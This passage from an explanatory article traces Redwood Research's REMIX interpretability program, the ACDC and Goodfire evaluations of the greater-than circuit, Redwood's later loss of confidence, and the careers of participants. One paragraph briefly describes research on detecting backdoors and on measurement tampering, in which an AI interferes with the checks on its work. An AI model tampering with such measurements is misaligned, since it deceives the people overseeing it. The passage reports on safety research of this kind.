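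Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against the greater-than circuit, which Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. In their headline result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit had 262 connections as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

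The result also depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues tried many thresholds and measured how well ACDC separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from all the others. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing would normally score about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853, more than two other methods, when it compared the model's full predictions before and after each removal. When it used the probability difference instead, it scored 0.461, well below the other methods' 0.812 and 0.706. The headline run used the probability difference with a well-chosen threshold, so users should not expect results that good in general.

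To build the reference circuit for testing ACDC, Conmy and colleagues had to decide which connections the original description implied. They left some out because those would have made up more than half of the circuit. They acknowledged that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones, so when ACDC disagrees with such a circuit, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

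ACDC's developers also checked it against other known circuits, including the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python docstrings that came from a different program. In one IOI run, ACDC took eight minutes to find nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had identified by hand. It tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer, because removing them can improve the score.

Researchers have continued to automate the search for circuits since then. *MechRL* (2026), which cites the greater-than paper, used reinforcement learning to train a single system to find circuits for twelve behaviors in GPT-2 small.

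### Goodfire's replication

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later used the greater-than task to test a different kind of method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. These networks imitate a model's MLPs using many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. Single features are meant to be easier to understand than single neurons. Goodfire chose greater-than because researchers already knew a good deal about its circuit and because it relies heavily on MLPs.

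Goodfire selected the most influential of the transcoders' 589,824 features for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then examined how they responded to about 100 other start years. Some features promoted larger numbers, as expected. One of the strongest did so almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another was active only for start years from 1706 to 1714, and a third only for 1711. One influential feature favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

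Goodfire also found features without a clear counterpart in the 2023 results. One promoted even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five.

Goodfire concluded that transcoders can find relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original study, but that the picture was "somewhat less clean". The very narrow features resembled a table of special cases more than a general comparison. Goodfire had chosen them using only one start year, 11, which would tend to pick out features specialized for that year, so their narrowness is not strong evidence of memorization. The company acknowledged that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its transcoders were also an imperfect substitute for the real MLPs, with a token accuracy of 59%,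 so some of the untidiness may come from the transcoders rather than GPT-2 small.

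## What Redwood concluded, and where participants went

Redwood conceded in the REMIX announcement that the research "might end up not being very useful", and Shlegeris explained why there. He called the work "streetlight interpretability", after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He suspected that behaviors like IOI, in which the model follows a simple algorithm, were the exception. He thought language models mostly rely on "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". Redwood had begun to study how a model chooses between "is" and "was", and the choice seemed to depend on many small effects, which Shlegeris guessed was more typical.

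He also told REMIX applicants that he still found each new example useful, but thought it plausible that the returns would diminish after about ten more projects. REMIX could have reached that number by itself, since 30 people working in threes make ten groups. This gives more weight to his remark that the program was run partly to train people. Even so, he thought streetlight interpretability looked "pretty good", and the organizers called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover.

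### The "is" and "was" study

Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, carried out the "is" and "was" study and never published most of his interpretability work. The fullest account of that work is Shlegeris and Greenblatt's recollection in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded more than two years after the events and released about five months later, in January 2026.

Greenblatt wanted a behavior that mattered to the model's performance, whether or not it was easy to explain. Choosing between "is" and "was" accounts for a relatively large part of a language model's loss, and almost anything in the text can be relevant to the choice. For example, either word could follow "The museum, which opened in 1920," and the better guess depends on the tense of the surrounding sentences, the kind of document and whether the museum still exists.

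He worked with models of two to four layers and rewrote each one as a sum of terms. The first-order terms describe how individual words affect the prediction on their own, and the higher-order terms describe how words act in combination. He studied plots and read a great deal of web text to try to work out what each term did and which terms he could drop. The approach worked better on specially built models whose computations were polynomials, because those were easier to break into terms. By the fifth order, the calculations needed so much compute that they were hard to run, and Redwood spent a lot of effort on code to make them possible.

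Greenblatt says he got "moderately far". He found many layered heuristics. Much of the prediction came from adding up the effects of individual words, but a second-order term subtracted a correction, a third-order term adjusted the result again, and an MLP computed something else. Capitalized words got a bit more attention in some cases. He saw no easy way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine learning model.

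Greenblatt concluded from this that interpretability researchers often mislead themselves. An experiment may correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behavior, but the researcher then reports it as the explanation without asking what fraction of the effect it accounts for. Many small mechanisms may produce the rest. He cautioned that he had studied only small models, though his sense is that larger ones mostly don't make things easier.

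Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest a deeper reason for the mess. Biologists can describe a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein are attached and so interact far more with each other than with anything else. A transformer may have no such natural units above the level of its basic arithmetic, in which case every simpler description loses a lot. The greater-than circuit is some evidence against this conjecture, since a fairly compact explanation predicted even the model's mistakes. But comparing years has clear right answers, which is the kind of behavior Shlegeris thought unrepresentative.

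### How Redwood lost confidence

Causal scrubbing, which let Redwood measure how good an explanation was, added to the doubts. Redwood tried it on several explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. Shlegeris recalls that the scores were "pretty unimpressive" and that this shook the team, which had thought it understood some of these behaviors well. He gives no figures, but he presumably means scores like the 35% for the standard account of induction, although that one had not surprised Redwood at the time.

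Shlegeris remembers a week in about December 2022 when the participants in Redwood's mechanistic interpretability bootcamp, evidently REMIX, had time off. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks and asked himself whether the field made sense and deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He became steadily more skeptical.

Greenblatt puts the change earlier, saying that "certainly prior to REMIX we were already much more pessimistic". If he is right, Redwood brought in dozens of people to do a kind of research that its staff were already losing confidence in. Redwood had warned applicants about the limits of the work in its announcement, but the announcement was hopeful overall and came out only weeks before most participants were due to arrive. The two recollections are compatible if Redwood's confidence had been falling for months and Shlegeris made up his mind during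 the break.

Greenblatt also attributes the change partly to the staff's sense that Redwood was not advancing the state of the art, which itself looked less advanced than they had believed. He felt that papers in the field had implied a firmer understanding than their authors had, though he acknowledges that Redwood may have read them carelessly.

The other problem was finding a use for the explanations. Shlegeris and Greenblatt looked for safety problems that nobody could solve without examining a model's internals. Even for those, the sensible first project often did not require an explanation that a human could understand. Greenblatt points to later work on auditing games, in which researchers try to find a problem deliberately trained into a model. He says researchers have so far succeeded by noticing that individual features are active, without needing a detailed account of how the model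 works.

### Early 2023 and the later verdict

In the first half of 2023 Redwood kept working with model internals but mostly stopped trying to explain them. It looked for problems where access to the internals should give an advantage over black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

In one project, Redwood tried to detect backdoors while a model was running. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Redwood began with complicated methods, some drawing on causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple ones worked better. In another project, it produced a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with the measurements people use to check its work. The simplest methods worked best there too. Redwood also wrote up ideas about consistency losses, which penalize a model during training when its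 answers are inconsistent with each other, but found no experiment it was excited about. Shlegeris thinks this work was a step in the right direction, although he regrets that the test settings were so strange and abstract.

Looking back, Shlegeris says Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically", and Greenblatt finds that reasonable. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan would have to contain.

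His reasons are largely about Redwood. He chose interpretability partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but that turned out not to be the most important skill. He now thinks Redwood is best at working out what to do when a company is in a hurry and has little to spend on safety. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand models so well that nobody would have to make such compromises, so it made little use of that strength. He thinks that if Redwood was going to study model internals at all, it should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, running the simplest experiments first and reporting whatever looked interesting.

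Greenblatt puts more of the blame on execution. He says Redwood's staff were "just generically not being very good researchers", with poor judgment about when to give up and how to try an idea with little effort. He also worries that Redwood has since overcorrected and now avoids ambitious research that might be enormously valuable.

Neither of them concludes that others should abandon the field. Shlegeris says he now believes interpretability research may be worthwhile for reasons other than the original ones, and that the IOI paper helped the field, if only by showing that things would not work out as neatly as people wanted. Both praise Neel Nanda's attitude. They say he assumes the field contains some good projects, picks a few and gets them done, often with fellows from MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers. Shlegeris calls this "a very constructive way to relate to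 stuff". Redwood, by contrast, tended to fix on a goal, such as predicting "is" and "was", and to be annoyed when it fell short.

A REMIX project can look like a success or a failure depending on whether one takes Nanda's attitude or Greenblatt's. The greater-than study fits Nanda's approach because it took a tractable behavior and explained a good part of it. It did little to answer Greenblatt's question of how much of a language model's total behavior people can explain this way. That question matters more to anyone who hopes to certify that a model is safe by examining its internals, and Greenblatt thinks some people at Anthropic have relied too heavily on that hope.

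### Outside views in 2023

In early 2023, while Redwood was changing direction, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, still cited REMIX as one of several efforts to get many more people into the field. He was introducing a series of critical essays, which argued that interpretability research was not very productive and that, despite the many papers, a large gap remained between the research and useful engineering.

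Greenblatt replied that he would not necessarily argue for more people doing interpretability, and that Shlegeris probably agreed. He thought too much effort might already be going into it, and he cared far more about the quality and direction of the work than about how many people did it. Someone answered that they had assumed REMIX was largely about bringing people in, a fair assumption since training was one of the program's stated aims. They also asked whether Redwood had published its lessons.

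The anonymous critique of Redwood posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that spring was harsher. The critics had heard in conversations that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They also understood that Redwood would not pursue this line of research for more than another six months, and asked whether the program had been justified "under even optimistic assumptions". In a later comment, they estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone into scaling up projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They named REMIX as an example but did not say how much it cost.

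The claim about mentorship is secondhand, and the critics did not say which projects had failed. The claim is still plausible, because the critics put Redwood's research staff at 10 that spring, very few to mentor a program of that size. The greater-than project, which succeeded, had its own supervisor, Variengien.

Thomas replied that trying to grow too quickly was the most important error Redwood had made so far. Two people at its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times. He had feared that waiting for a very clear research plan before growing would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He was writing mainly about staff and did not mention REMIX. He also said that Redwood considered causal scrubbing its most significant output, substantially more important than the IOI paper. This is consistent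 with Redwood's loss of confidence, because a test that exposes weak explanations is useful even to people who are unhappy with the results.

Others defended Redwood more directly. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised it, worried that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad, especially early on. His main example was Redwood's earlier work on adversarial training, and his argument applies less to the complaint about missing mentors. Nanda thought causal scrubbing was about as good as the IOI paper and had influenced other interpretability groups.

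The critics also proposed nearly the opposite of REMIX. Redwood could give about 20 early-career researchers roughly $100,000 each for a year of interpretability work, speak with them about once a month, and then hire or further fund those who did well. Nanda liked the idea but did not think money was the obstacle. Somebody would have to run the program, and it was not clear that beginners would do good work with so little guidance. Nanda and the critics were both worried about the shortage of experienced mentors, which neither a crowded month in Berkeley nor a year of grants would quickly fix.

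### What participants did next

Few REMIX participants are publicly known, so their later careers are hard to trace. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the greater-than project. Hanna and colleagues thanked Redwood for a program that "provided many of the ideas, techniques, and collaborations behind this paper", and for computing and travel support after it ended. Hanna and Liu ran the first experiments together, and Hanna then ran the final ones and drafted the paper. Hanna later described the study in connection with a Google PhD Fellowship, so the work remained part of Hanna's academic career. The later careers of Liu, and of Barton and Jain, who studied memorization, are less clear.

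Oliver Hayman's prototype contributed to ACDC, the tool for finding circuits automatically, but that does not show what Hayman did next. In the ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues wrote that they depended on REMIX's support, but did not say which of them had attended. Three of them were still in the field two years later, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) listed Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind, Stefan Heimersheim at Apollo Research and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI as coauthors. Conmy had worked on the IOI paper before REMIX began, so the program could not have introduced him to the subject.

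The same list includes Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, by then at Apollo Research. He and Garriga-Alonso had helped develop Redwood's methods, so their careers show that people who left Redwood continued to work on interpretability, not that REMIX trained them. *Chris MacLeod* also describes someone on the teaching side, who went on to work with METR, which tests what AI models can do, and did technical recruiting for FAR.AI.

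The only figure for hiring also comes from METR. In spring 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, someone who worked there wrote that Redwood's efforts to build the field were ARC Evals' largest source of new staff, having produced three employees and two people on work trials. The writer, who admitted to being socially very close to Redwood, was counting MLAB, REMIX and people who had worked at Redwood or applied there, so it is unclear how many of the five, if any, attended REMIX. Any who did had moved from explaining models to testing them, which would be a good result for AI safety in general but not for interpretability.

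No public source names a participant whom Redwood went on to hire, although the organizers had said they might recruit from the program. The critics did cite someone they described as current or former Redwood staff and a participant in "MLAB / REMIX", without specifying which program. That person complained that unused servers had run up bills of more than $10,000 and that nobody hurried to shut them down. Redwood was in a poor position to hire in any case. According to the critics, about ten people had left through several rounds of layoffs and other departures.

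A complete list of participants' later jobs would not show how much REMIX affected their careers. The organizers selected people who could program, were curious about how models work and could spare a month on short notice, and many of them might have entered the field anyway. A fair estimate would require comparing participants with similar applicants who did not attend. Crediting the program with a particular paper, as Hanna and colleagues do, is much easier because they can say where their ideas and collaborators came from. Redwood also supported them for longer than the program lasted, so their paper did not result from a month's training alone.

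### Whether REMIX ran again

Redwood Research wrote on its website that REMIX "ran for the first time" that winter, which suggests it once expected to repeat the program. There is no sign that it did, and as of September 2025 the page mentioned no second run. Given what Shlegeris and Greenblatt say about their change of mind, Redwood had little reason to train another group in research it no longer wanted to do.

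According to *Nate Thomas*, a short staff biography from Redwood Research, Thomas led Redwood for two years, then became chief executive of Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley that began as an office run by Redwood, and remained chair of Redwood's board. Thomas later invited applications for Constellation's Visiting Researcher Program and its Astra Fellowship, which also took place in Berkeley in winter but were separate from REMIX and run by a different organization.
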